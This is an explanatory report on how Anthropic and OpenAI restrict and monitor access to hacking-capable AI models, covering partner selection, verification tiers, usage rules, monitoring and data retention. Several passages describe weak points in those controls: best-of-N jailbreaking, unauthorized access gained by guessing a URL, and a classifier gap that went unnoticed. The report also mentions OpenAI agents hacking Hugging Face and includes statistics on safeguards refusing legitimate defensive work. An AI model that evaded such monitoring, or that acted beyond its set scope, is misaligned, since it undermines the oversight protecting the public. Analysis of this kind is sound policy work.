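Anthropic told The New York Times that it was keeping the group small for safety and security reasons, and that organizations asking for access might differ in their ability to evaluate such a model safely. That concern is reasonable for an unknown company, but less so for Germany's national cybersecurity agency.

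### Lobbying for a place

There was no application form, so organizations lobbied for access. Anthropic said governments and companies had bombarded it with calls. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, published in June, reports that organizations had spent two months pressing the company for access behind the scenes. Operational technology companies raised the issue at industry roundtables, and American Water, a large utility, met the national cyber director to discuss Mythos and related threats. GARP, an association of risk professionals, quoted a vice chair of the Federal Reserve as saying that banks of all sizes had expressed concern about access.

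The pressure may have worked, since the June expansion included power and water, and Anthropic said that talks with the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government had shaped its choices. This probably improved the list. But lobbying takes money and contacts, which gives a large utility an advantage over most small hospitals. Outsiders cannot tell how many places went to organizations that asked persistently and how many to those Anthropic identified as important on its own.

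### The route for open-source maintainers

Open-source maintainers, who look after freely shared code, could apply separately through a program called Claude for Open Source, and the Linux Foundation also arranged access. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, the foundation's chief executive, Jim Zemlin (2026), argued that maintainers had long lacked the advanced security tools that large companies could afford, and that they would get these ones for free. The foundation left the arrangements to its project Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security. Even this route was not independent of the industry, because Alpha-Omega's backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and several Glasswing partners.

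An invitation did not always lead to access. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) recounts that representatives of Alpha-Omega offered access to Mythos Preview to the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program that the model later scanned. The developer accepted and signed a contract but never received access. After some weeks and talk of a "hiccup", someone who already had the model offered to run the scan and send a report.

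Curl has more than twenty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and servers, so it meets any test based on how many people depend on it. Its developer missed out on direct access because of an administrative failure. The developer did not mind much, having little time to experiment with prompts, and thought a first report would be useful whoever produced it.

A busy volunteer may find a good bug report more useful than access to the model. Anthropic took the same approach on a larger scale when it scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, which helped far more projects than could have joined the program. But someone still has to check each finding and write the fix, and Zemlin noted that maintainers were already struggling with a growing number of AI-generated bug reports. Maintainers without access also could not rerun the model when they needed to, for example before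 each new version. In June Anthropic listed maintainers of critical open-source software among its priorities for further expansion, which suggests that many of them still lacked access.

### The case for starting with the biggest

The best defense of Anthropic's choices is that when time is short, places should go to the organizations that can protect the most people. Apple can repair an iPhone flaw for all its customers, whereas a hospital that finds the same flaw can only report it and wait for a fix. ABI Research, a technology research firm, likewise called it practical to start with large software and security companies.

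Keeping the group small also limits the risk of leaks but does not remove it. Bloomberg reported that on launch day a group of Discord users got into Mythos Preview by guessing its web address. According to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a contractor's systems.

David Mussington, a former senior CISA official, rejected this defense in HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*. Writing before the June expansion, he argued that Glasswing "protects the protected", while the organizations with the most to gain, such as rural electric cooperatives, regional hospitals and water utilities in smaller communities, had no access. He wanted to reach them through the federal agencies responsible for each industry.

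But Mussington also says that these organizations lack security teams able to run advanced AI tools. A rural hospital with access to Mythos Preview would be no safer if it had nobody to use it. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, similarly told Nextgov/FCW that companies that get access still have to decide where to start and what to fix first. The hospital's equipment suppliers could do more with the model, and so could an agency that passed on what it learned.

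The argument from coverage justifies excluding most small organizations in April, but not the makers of industrial equipment, whose fixes would have reached thousands of utilities. It also supports earlier access for CISA, if the agency had enough staff to use the model. By this standard, Anthropic's first list was too narrow, and the June additions of power, water and hardware companies were a correction.

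The number of people who depend on a product is also only part of what matters. The biggest software companies already have the best security teams, and a model may find more flaws per hour in code that nobody has examined closely. A product's fame is a poor predictor of how many flaws remain. Mythos Preview found hundreds in Firefox but only one in curl. Anthropic could have reserved some places for maintainers of important software that nobody had audited well.

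Even a perfectly chosen list of 200 partners would have been a stopgap. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so the list would have covered at most about one in a thousand of them.

### Does Anthropic pick winners?

Anthropic's choice of who gets the best tools also influences which companies do well. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI the "kingmakers" of cybersecurity because access to models is now a competitive advantage, along with talent, data and infrastructure. *Project Glasswing*, an analysis by the market research firm Forrester, argues that many security vendors, including those outside the first group, now depend on Anthropic, at least until an equally capable model appears.

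Anthropic has business ties to several of the companies it chose. Amazon and Google are investors in Anthropic and, like Microsoft, sell its models through their cloud services. Google also competes with Anthropic through its own Gemini models. Samsung and SK hynix joined an Anthropic funding round as "strategic infrastructure partners". Korea JoongAng Daily's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations including Korean firms and government* called their inclusion a natural extension of that relationship.

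These ties do not prove favoritism, because almost any list of the world's most important software would include Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Samsung and SK hynix also fit the stated aim of adding hardware makers. But either a neutral or a biased process could have produced these names, and outsiders cannot tell which one did without the scoring or the list of rejected candidates. Publishing the method would be the easiest way for Anthropic to answer the charge.

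The objection is more serious for security vendors. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had good reason to check their own code, which many other companies rely on for protection. But they also had a chance to learn what the model could do, and what products they might build around it, before smaller rivals did. Nozomi plans to use advanced AI models in its own platform to find flaws in industrial equipment, so membership can help a company improve its products as well as fix those it has already sold. A vendor that waits a few months for the same model could lose customers.

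OpenAI's program gave some of these vendors an alternative to Anthropic. By June it was offering vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions. But an excluded vendor still needed approval from one of two AI developers, both of which were considering selling shares to the public and had a commercial interest in whom they approved.

### Antitrust law

Madhavi Singh argues in ProMarket, a competition-policy site, that Glasswing risks breaking Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade. Singh worries that powerful companies are exchanging technical information in private, which can be illegal even if they never discuss prices, and that members could be refusing as a group to deal with outsiders. Singh gives the example of Google, which can secure its browser and other products while competitors lack access. The competitors' products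 would then be easier to attack when similar models become public.

Mozilla, which competes with Google's Chrome, used Mythos Preview to fix Firefox in April, which weakens the browser example. Singh also points out that OpenAI, Meta and Oracle are missing, but they may be among the more than 40 partners whose names were secret. The example of smaller security companies is stronger, because CrowdStrike had access that many of its rivals lacked.

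Section 1 applies to agreements between companies. Singh's argument about a joint refusal would be strong if the partners had helped decide whom to exclude, but the public evidence suggests that Anthropic made that choice, though it consulted its partners before the June expansion. American courts are reluctant to force a single company to supply its competitors. According to another ProMarket article, the Supreme Court's 2004 Trinko decision greatly narrowed the circumstances in which even a monopolist has such a duty.

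The exchange of information among partners is the more plausible legal problem. Anthropic asked partners to share findings and best practices with each other as far as they could. Sharing the details of a flaw in common software protects everyone who uses it and is hard to mistake for cartel behavior. The legal concern would be greater if partners also shared product plans, and outsiders have no way to check whether they do.

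Singh proposes that the companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, a formal opinion on whether a planned collaboration is likely to break the law. The department issued several letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to cooperate on protective equipment. A letter could limit what partners share, how long their exclusive access lasts and whether they may use the model to improve commercial products. It would make a later lawsuit much less likely, though still possible. This seems proportionate, since it would put an outside check on the group without delaying repairs for long.

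It would not settle who should choose the members. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from companies and governments might eventually be the best place for large security projects of this kind. On 6 October, it instead opened its own expanded program to applications from security teams and moved the existing Glasswing members into one of that program's tiers.

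## Choosing partners by application

By October 2026, security teams could apply to Anthropic for access by form instead of waiting for an invitation. They could choose one of three levels of access and, at the lowest level, expect an answer in about two days. OpenAI had begun taking applications eight months earlier. Both companies still rely on their own judgment when granting access to the most dangerous abilities, but most defenders can now read at least some of the requirements before they apply.

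Anthropic had relied on its choice of partners to prevent misuse, so it needed better safeguards before it could widen access. In June, it wrote that it had no safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of the model's hacking skills, and that it knew of no other developer that did. By 21 August it was more confident, and *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes work on classifiers that would let Anthropic widen access without giving attackers the model's offensive skills.

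The company began by giving people the model's results. It argued that direct access is the riskiest arrangement because a malicious user can try to steer the model toward harmful work, while a user who receives only a patch or an alert has far less opportunity to do so. Enterprise customers could therefore scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security, and security vendors started building the model into their tools.

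On 6 October, Anthropic rebuilt its Cyber Verification Program to let organizations apply directly for access to its Mythos models. The old version had a single level and covered only the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. The new one has three levels. Anthropic can now decide which kinds of work a model will do for a company and relax only the blocks that prevent that work, rather than having to grant or refuse access to the whole model.

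### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules, which often mention penetration tests and red teams. A penetration test is an authorized attempt to break into a system, and a red team is a group that imitates attackers to find an organization's weaknesses.

| Tier | Main uses | Who may apply | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analyzing malware, checking whether suspected flaws are real | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
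| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration tests, building exploits and other attack tools | Organizations | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organizations | None set |

The program is for people whose legitimate requests get blocked. Those who only want to review code, patch known flaws or sort security alerts don't need it, because the public models do that work.

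Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. Anthropic has in mind independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters, who report flaws to companies for a reward. They need a paid plan, a physical government ID and a phone, in case Anthropic asks for a live selfie. The lead developer of curl, who never got the promised access to Mythos Preview, could now apply for Defense Access without going through a foundation.

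Each organization submits one application, through an administrator of the account it plans to use. Organizations that use an Enterprise plan or Anthropic's developer console can apply for any tier, but those on the smaller Team plan can apply only for Defense Access. For Defense Access, Anthropic verifies the business, asks what its security team does, and has the organization attest to basic account security.

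Red Team Access requires evidence of competence as well as identity. An established testing firm needs only one of the following, in its own name:

- authority to assign numbers in CVE, the public catalog of known software flaws;
- full membership in FIRST, an international association of incident response teams;
- a recent credit in CVE for finding a flaw;
- an accreditation for security testing, such as CREST.

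Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually won't be enough. For Specialized Access, applicants must show that they are authorized to test critical systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government.

The review times are targets, and Red Team reviews have already taken more than two weeks because of heavy demand. An applicant that qualifies for a lower tier gets access to it while its application for the higher tier is still under review.

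A refused applicant keeps any tier that Anthropic did approve, along with the public models, and can apply again after seven days. Anthropic recommends reapplying mainly when the applicant's situation has changed or its evidence has improved. Applicants can't edit or cancel an application after submitting it, so a mistake may delay them by a week. Anthropic's criteria are much more transparent than they were for Glasswing, but the rules include no appeal process, so a refused applicant can only apply again.

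### Three invented applicants

Suppose a hospital's security team wants help analyzing malware and identifying which newly reported flaws affect its systems. Both tasks fall under Defense Access. An administrator applies as a business and supplies the hospital's legal name, address and registration number, proof of the administrator's identity, and a description of the team's work. The hospital must also attest that staff use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days. These rules tighten on 15 December. The hospital should hear back in about two days.

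The hospital can't get a higher tier simply because lives depend on it. Anthropic says Defense Access suits most operators of critical infrastructure. If the hospital had its own red team, that team could apply for Red Team Access, but if it hires outside testers, only the testing firm can apply.

Now take a testing firm that is two years old and has two certified testers, but no accreditation, no FIRST membership and no CVE credit. It can still reach Red Team Access, because Anthropic has a separate route for smaller firms. The firm must submit all of these:

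- a business registration at least one year old;
- public information about its testing services;
- proof that at least two testers hold certifications in offensive security, such as OSCP;
- a redacted statement of work, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

The firm has the minimum number of testers, so it would fall short if one resigned. A single recent CVE credit in the firm's name would remove that risk because it replaces the whole list. The firm must apply from an Enterprise or console account and attest to stricter security controls, including background checks. It would probably get Defense Access within days and wait two weeks or more for the rest. It would still need separate approval to use the model for client work, which is most of a testing firm's business.

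The last applicant is a power company's red team, which tests the systems that control the grid. Anthropic names power grids as an example of what Specialized Access is for. But the team has to say which of its tasks Red Team Access blocks, so it makes sense to get that tier first and keep a record of what the model refuses.

To get Red Team Access, the company needs proof of a functioning security program. This can be a current certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, a common international standard for managing security, or a paid bug bounty program that has run for at least 12 months. Because the company operates critical infrastructure, it can instead cite a security obligation that applies to its sector. It must provide its listing in the sector's registry, name the team and its lead, and give the approximate headcount. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves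 each test in advance, and provide one piece of evidence that the team is skilled: certified members, published research or talks, or a redacted internal test report.

To apply for Specialized Access, the team adds proof of its authority over grid systems, its list of blocked tasks and more security controls. It may wait a long time for an answer, and if its list is unconvincing, it will stay in Red Team Access. The team has much less information for estimating its chances than the hospital and the small firm, which can use the published rules. Even so, Anthropic warns that meeting the listed requirements doesn't guarantee approval.

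### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI accepted applications from the start. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot on 5 February, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals whose legitimate security work ran into OpenAI's safeguards could verify their identity to face fewer restrictions. The blogger Willison (2026) writes that users submit a photo of a government-issued ID, which the identity company Persona processes. Teams that needed even more permissive models could express interest in an invite-only program.

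On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI added more tiers and offered the highest ones GPT-5.4-Cyber. It had trained this version of GPT-5.4 to refuse fewer security tasks and to examine compiled software without the source code. Most commercial programs reach customers in compiled form. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI promised to expand the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but it first gave the new model to a limited group of vetted vendors, organizations and researchers.

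Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 organizations that had signed up, seven of them banks. Five of the 17 had also been among the 11 partners Anthropic named for Glasswing: Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. At this stage, the open and closed programs were reaching many of the same companies.

In May OpenAI set out three levels of access to its next model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the answers differed, using a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. For an ordinary user, GPT-5.5 declined to write an exploit and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. For a verified defender, it wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but would not help run the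 exploit against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber built that attack and tried it on a test machine.

The first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber differed from GPT-5.5 mainly in refusing fewer requests, and OpenAI did not expect it to be much more capable. An update in June made it somewhat more capable. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports a score of 85.6% on CyberGym, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5.

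Defenders were still running into refusals from all the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). On 10 August OpenAI reorganized access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for advanced research and testing. It also introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for Red members. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives results from an internal test made up of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together:

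| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue membership made almost no difference here because it removed only the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had also learned in training to refuse dangerous requests like these, and OpenAI had to train another model to change that. The test leaves out routine defensive work, where Blue may help much more.

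OpenAI has since reduced what the lower tier offers. Blue members get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards unless the user has Red. Individuals can apply only for Blue. Red is for approved businesses, which need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, the specialist model that OpenAI announced on 5 November. OpenAI is phasing out GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is open only to customers who already had it. Anthropic, by contrast, includes its most capable model for security work, Mythos 5.2, in its lowest tier but limits what members can do with it.

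According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a company completes an intake form and verifies its business through Persona, and OpenAI then checks whether it is eligible and suitable before approving it for Blue, Red or both. OpenAI's troubleshooting guide says individuals need hardware security keys as well as an identity check. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

### Wide access or a short list?

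OpenAI presented its program as fairer than Anthropic's. According to Axios, Fouad Matin, an OpenAI cyber researcher, told reporters in April that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI said that deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves was neither practical nor appropriate. It wanted clear, objective criteria, such as strong identity checks, and planned to automate more of the process over time. It also expected other developers to release many models with similar skills, including open-weight ones, and therefore considered it urgent to equip defenders first.

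The practical part of this argument is strong, since no company can handpick the hundreds of thousands of defenders that Anthropic itself expected to need such tools. But wide eligibility does little for a water utility that can't pay for the model or has nobody to run it. OpenAI tried to address this in September by committing $1 billion to subsidized access, training and technical support for essential services, as announced in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*.

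OpenAI's claim to objectivity is less convincing. Its reviewers consider an applicant's identity, the risks and the intended use, but also the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem." This last criterion requires a judgment about importance, much like the one Anthropic made when it chose Glasswing's members. OpenAI's help pages also have nothing as specific as Anthropic's lists of acceptable evidence, so Anthropic's process is now the more transparent of the two, although it began as the more secretive.

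A short list is safer in some ways because a developer with 50 partners can know each one fairly well, while a developer with thousands of members has to depend much more on automated monitoring. This matters because identity checks don't show what people intend to do. A certified tester may be dishonest, and a criminal may steal an honest tester's account. OpenAI says on its application form for organizations that it does not expect the extra checks to prevent all misuse.

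Vetting users also does not stop a model from misbehaving on its own. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber, it was still investigating how its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved, but OpenAI warned that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from both misuse and misalignment, in which a model pursues something its developers did not intend. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained its newest security model to stay within the scope that researchers set.

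The danger of admitting the wrong person depends on what the model lets them do that they couldn't do before. In the spring, OpenAI was mostly relaxing refusals on models that the public could already use, so an impostor would have gained relatively little. Anthropic was distributing a model that was better at building exploits than any other. Both companies have since moved toward each other's position. In August, OpenAI delayed its Astra model after the model showed critical hacking abilities in safety tests. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that in November the company gave GPT-6 Cyber to only a small number of approved customers, out of concern that attackers could use it to greatly strengthen their attacks. Anthropic, with better classifiers, opened its lower tiers to anyone who met the requirements.

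This compromise seems sensible. If Anthropic wrongly approves someone for Defense Access, the model should still refuse to develop exploits for them. A mistake in the higher tiers could do far more damage, so slower reviews and some discretion are easier to justify there. That discretion could also bring back favoritism, and neither company publishes figures on whom it turns down.

### Biology

Anthropic and OpenAI also run access programs for biology, but the head-start argument applies poorly there. A few months of exclusive access can make software permanently safer because its makers can patch the flaws they find. A vaccine or drug, by contrast, has to be developed, tested and manufactured before it reaches people one at a time, and many biological threats have no good countermeasure. Finding a new weakness in human immunity may mostly create knowledge that someone could misuse for years.

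A head start still has some value, because researchers could use a capable model to design vaccines, improve diagnostic tests or prepare for outbreaks. OpenAI includes this work among its approved uses. But such defenses take much longer to develop than the few months that Glasswing's partners had, and researchers can only prepare for threats they have thought of. Developers therefore have little reason to expect that lifting restrictions on biology will be safe after partners have had the model for a while.

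These programs mainly exist to let legitimate research continue where safeguards would otherwise block it, while keeping those safeguards on for everyone else. In August, Anthropic said that Claude Fable would keep blocking professional queries about biology and drug development, which left most biologists and chemists with the less capable Opus models. Opus also has biology classifiers that can interfere with research, and Anthropic told applicants to a rare disease grant program that projects likely to trigger them might qualify for exemptions.

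By then, Anthropic was working with the US government on a program to give life scientists access to the Mythos models, and had enrolled the first participants. In September, IntuitionLabs, a vendor that writes about AI in the life sciences, described the Life Sciences Verification Program as invite-only. Since the launch of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic has said that researchers can apply, but its product page lists no tiers, evidence or review times, so a biologist knows much less about what to submit than a penetration tester does. Membership of the Cyber Verification Program doesn't help a biologist, because it changes only the safeguards on security work.

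OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, which must request an application through their account representative. OpenAI reviews each institution's biosafety and security controls and its intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but OpenAI still blocks anything associated with weapons or other acute risks. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

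OpenAI also has a public form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, for organizations that want to use its mainline models in biology. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and describe research that fits their institution's mission. They must also have channels for reporting misconduct and a named person who watches for insider threats. If they suspect unauthorized access or misuse, they must tell OpenAI within 24 hours. Organizations that want OpenAI's most capable biology models have to apply separately for GPT-Rosalind.

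Both OpenAI programs are for organizations, so an independent biologist has no equivalent of the individual route into Daybreak Blue. This is harsh on the few serious researchers who work alone, but an identity check is no substitute for an institution's supervision of its staff and laboratories. OpenAI has more reason to insist on that supervision in biology, where a mistake may be irreversible.

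## What partners may do and how the limits are enforced

Anthropic limits the tasks that approved partners may give a restricted model, the number of people who can use it and the clients they can use it for, and it monitors what they do. Since October 2026 it has published many of these rules for its Cyber Verification Program. It has published much less about the terms of Project Glasswing. Glasswing's members have moved into Specialized Access, the verification program's highest tier, but Anthropic lets them keep their old terms for the models they were already using.

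### Permitted and banned tasks

When Anthropic launched Glasswing in April, it said it expected work such as searching code for flaws, testing compiled programs without their source code, securing endpoints like laptops and servers, and penetration testing. The current program sorts such work into its three tiers. Defense Access also covers detection engineering, which means writing the rules that security software uses to spot an attack. Specialized Access lets members test critical systems, including those that run flights or move money between banks.

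The activities that Anthropic bans in every tier include:

- destroying data or devices on a large scale;
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload or crash a system so that nobody can use it;
- causing damage in the physical world;
- extortion;
- interfering with elections;
- any request with a stated malicious intent.

Testers may have trouble telling what some of these bans cover. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD lets an attacker crash a machine remotely, and the obvious way to confirm such a flaw is to crash a test machine. Anthropic presumably allows that and bans the same attack on a system people rely on, but its published list doesn't make that distinction. A power company's red team has a similar problem because it has to show, without destroying a turbine, that an intruder could destroy one.

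The ban on stated malicious intent will exclude only careless attackers, because a careful one will claim to own the target. It still gives Anthropic a clear reason to remove attackers who reveal their intent.

Anthropic warns that even when a member's tier allows a task, the model may refuse it or classifiers may stop it. A tester therefore can't tell from a refusal alone whether the task breaks the rules.

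### Work for clients

By default, members may use the model only on their own organization's code, products and infrastructure, which Anthropic calls internal use. Anthropic also counts independent bug bounty research as internal, even though the software belongs to someone else, if the researcher follows the program's rules and isn't working for a client. Work for customers is external use, and a member needs separate approval for each service or product it offers them.

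Anthropic distinguishes three types of external use by how much control the customer has over the model:

| Type | What the customer gets | Open to applications? |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Finished work, such as a report or repaired code, from staff who run the model and review its output | Yes |
| Constrained product | A defensive tool built on the model, with no way to direct the model or see its raw output | Yes, with Defense Access and data retention |
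| Unconstrained product | Any other product, such as one that accepts the customer's own prompts | No |

In early October, Anthropic was taking applications only for managed services, but it now takes them for constrained products as well. It aims to decide on each application in about a week. Applicants must name a security contact and a company officer who signs off.

A small testing firm with approval for a managed service could use the model to attack a client's network, with the client's permission, and hand over a report that its staff had checked. It could not forward the model's raw output or give the client a login. If it started serving clients before getting approval, Anthropic could remove it from the program.

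Without such a rule, vetting would achieve little, because a single approved vendor could give thousands of unvetted people access to the model. But the rule also makes access harder for small hospitals and water utilities that can't run the model themselves, because each vendor they depend on has to file another application before its product can reach them. Anthropic's distinctions seem to put the burden in roughly the right place, because they are strictest where customers could steer the model themselves.

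Anthropic also considers who ultimately benefits. It is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because it sees a higher risk that someone will repurpose the model's abilities or pass them on.

Members keep internal and client work apart by using workspaces, which are separate areas of an account with their own users and settings. Anthropic's smaller Team plan doesn't allow this separation because it gives program access to every user. A firm on that plan has to keep all client work out of the account until Anthropic approves the service.

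### Caps on the number of users

Red Team Access allows up to 75 users per organization and Specialized Access up to 25. Defense Access has no default limit for organizations, but an individual's approval covers only that person. In the two higher tiers, an organization can add people without reapplying, but only from the team it named in its application.

Every administrator of the organization's account in Anthropic's developer console also takes up a seat, whether or not they use the model. A company with Specialized Access and four administrators therefore has room for 21 testers. If the company exceeds the cap, all its workspaces lose program access until it is back within the limit. Adding one administrator could therefore stop a red team's work, so companies have a strong reason to keep the number of administrators small.

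The seat caps reduce the number of accounts that someone could steal or misuse, and they make unusual behavior easier to notice. But they don't limit how much each person does. Twenty-five people running automated agents could scan far more code than 75 people typing prompts, so a seat cap is a poor measure of an organization's hacking capability.

Anthropic advises organizations with several tiers to treat each one as privileged access. It says that only the few people whose work is blocked under Red Team Access should get Specialized Access, and that employees who do no security work should not have access to any tier.

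### Logins, keys and devices

The security controls become stricter with each tier:

| Tier | Controls the organization must have |
|---|---|
| Defense Access, until 15 December 2026 | Multi-factor authentication; API keys replaced at least every seven days |
| Defense Access, from 15 December 2026 | Phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication; no static or long-lived API keys |
| Red Team Access | Phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication; limits on API keys; accounts on the company's own domain; devices the organization controls; outbound network controls; background checks |
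| Specialized Access | Everything in Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides a password. If the second proof is a code, a criminal can trick an employee into typing it into a fake login page, then use it immediately on the real one. Phishing-resistant methods, such as a hardware security key, prevent this because the key responds only to the genuine site.

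An API key is a long string of characters that a program sends instead of a password. Anyone who copies the key can use the model as if they were the customer, and programmers often leave keys in shared code by accident. A seven-day limit means a stolen key soon stops working. Anthropic wants members to move to Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity to the company's existing login system and gets a credential that expires quickly, so there is no lasting secret to steal.

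Anthropic's instructions on keys are partly inconsistent. Its checklist for the two higher tiers asks for keys that the organization replaces every seven days, but its setup guide for the developer console requires those tiers to turn API keys off. Applicants should probably plan for the stricter requirement.

Outbound network controls limit which outside addresses a computer can contact. They make it harder for an intruder to send out stolen material or for an AI agent that misunderstands its task to attack the wrong company. Single sign-on puts an employee's access to many services behind one account, so when someone leaves, the organization can cut off their access in a single step.

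Anthropic can enforce some of these controls through software. A workspace in the console stays inactive until its settings meet the requirements for its tier. For background checks and device controls, Anthropic relies on the organization's attestation. Anthropic could act on a false attestation if it discovered one, but a careless member could go unnoticed for a long time.

### Monitoring without blocking

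Anthropic monitored Glasswing's first partners with probes, which are classifiers that analyze a model's internal activity while it works. It did not block flagged exchanges because the release was so limited and targeted.

If a flag doesn't block a request, it is useful only if someone acts on it. A penetration tester who builds exploits all day will trigger flags constantly, and so will a criminal using that tester's account, so a reviewer needs to see a pattern that distinguishes them, such as a sudden change of target or working hours. The current tiers combine monitoring with some blocking, so Anthropic now depends less on spotting such patterns in its lower tiers.

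Detecting patterns requires keeping the data. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets out a rule that the company keeps prompts and answers from Mythos-class models, including the public Fable versions, for 30 days. The rule took effect on 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It did not change consumer plans, where Anthropic already kept this data. It mainly affected companies that had negotiated zero data retention, under which Anthropic normally stores neither prompts nor answers.

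Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one gets through. The series as a whole is plainly an attack, even though each version may look like an isolated odd request. People running spying or extortion campaigns can also spread their work over many requests, sessions and accounts. A classifier that examines each exchange and then discards it would miss the connection between them.

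By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. A small set of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

The system depends on working classifiers. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that it had overlooked a gap in its chemical and biological classifiers for eleven months. Other monitoring of this kind could fail in the same way. If a gap in the hacking classifiers went unnoticed for as long, Anthropic would have deleted most of the relevant conversations long before anyone thought to look at them again.

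### Customers who can't share their data

Many companies understood why Anthropic wanted to keep their data but couldn't easily agree to it, especially in regulated industries. Strict rules can govern who sees privileged legal documents, non-public financial information or reports on drug safety. Letting another company store such material can also mean notifying every customer and changing contracts. This was awkward for Anthropic, because banks and hospitals are among the organizations it most wants defenders to secure.

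Under zero data retention agreements, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and it can store prompts and answers when needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. But it generally cannot go back and compare what was said in hundreds of separate conversations.

In the earlier version of the Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic tried a simple compromise by telling API customers with zero data retention to set up a separate workspace with retention turned on. That works for a bank testing a public website, but not for one whose security work involves the protected data itself.

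Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a more ambitious answer, announced in September. Anthropic designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers. They included an association whose members are the security chiefs of the largest American banks. The full version works as follows:

1. The customer stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, protected by its own encryption keys.
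2. Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to build cyber or biological weapons, and for stolen credentials.
3. The systems send any flag directly to the customer.
4. The customer's own staff investigate it. No Anthropic employee has to read the conversation.

Customers can choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, though a customer that keeps the data in its own cloud account pays the cloud provider for storage and transfers. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August.

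The system moves much of the enforcement work to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm now has to staff the alert queue itself. A large bank can do this and may even do it better than Anthropic, because its staff know which employee was supposed to test which system. A smaller company could easily leave alerts unreviewed.

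The arrangement also suits some threats better than others. A company has strong reason to investigate a flag showing that a thief is using its account, but much less reason to investigate misuse that its own managers ordered. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement what happens if a customer ignores a serious flag. Since Anthropic checks organizations before giving them restricted models, thieves and rogue employees are probably the bigger danger, and the arrangement seems reasonable for those threats.

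The interim arrangement is harder to defend, because it lets some of the customers with the most sensitive systems use one of the most dangerous models with the least monitoring. Anthropic planned to make the system broadly available in autumn 2026 but had not done so when it launched Mythos 5.2 in November. In the meantime, Anthropic lets eligible members of the Cyber Verification Program who already have zero data retention keep it when they use Mythos 5.2 internally.

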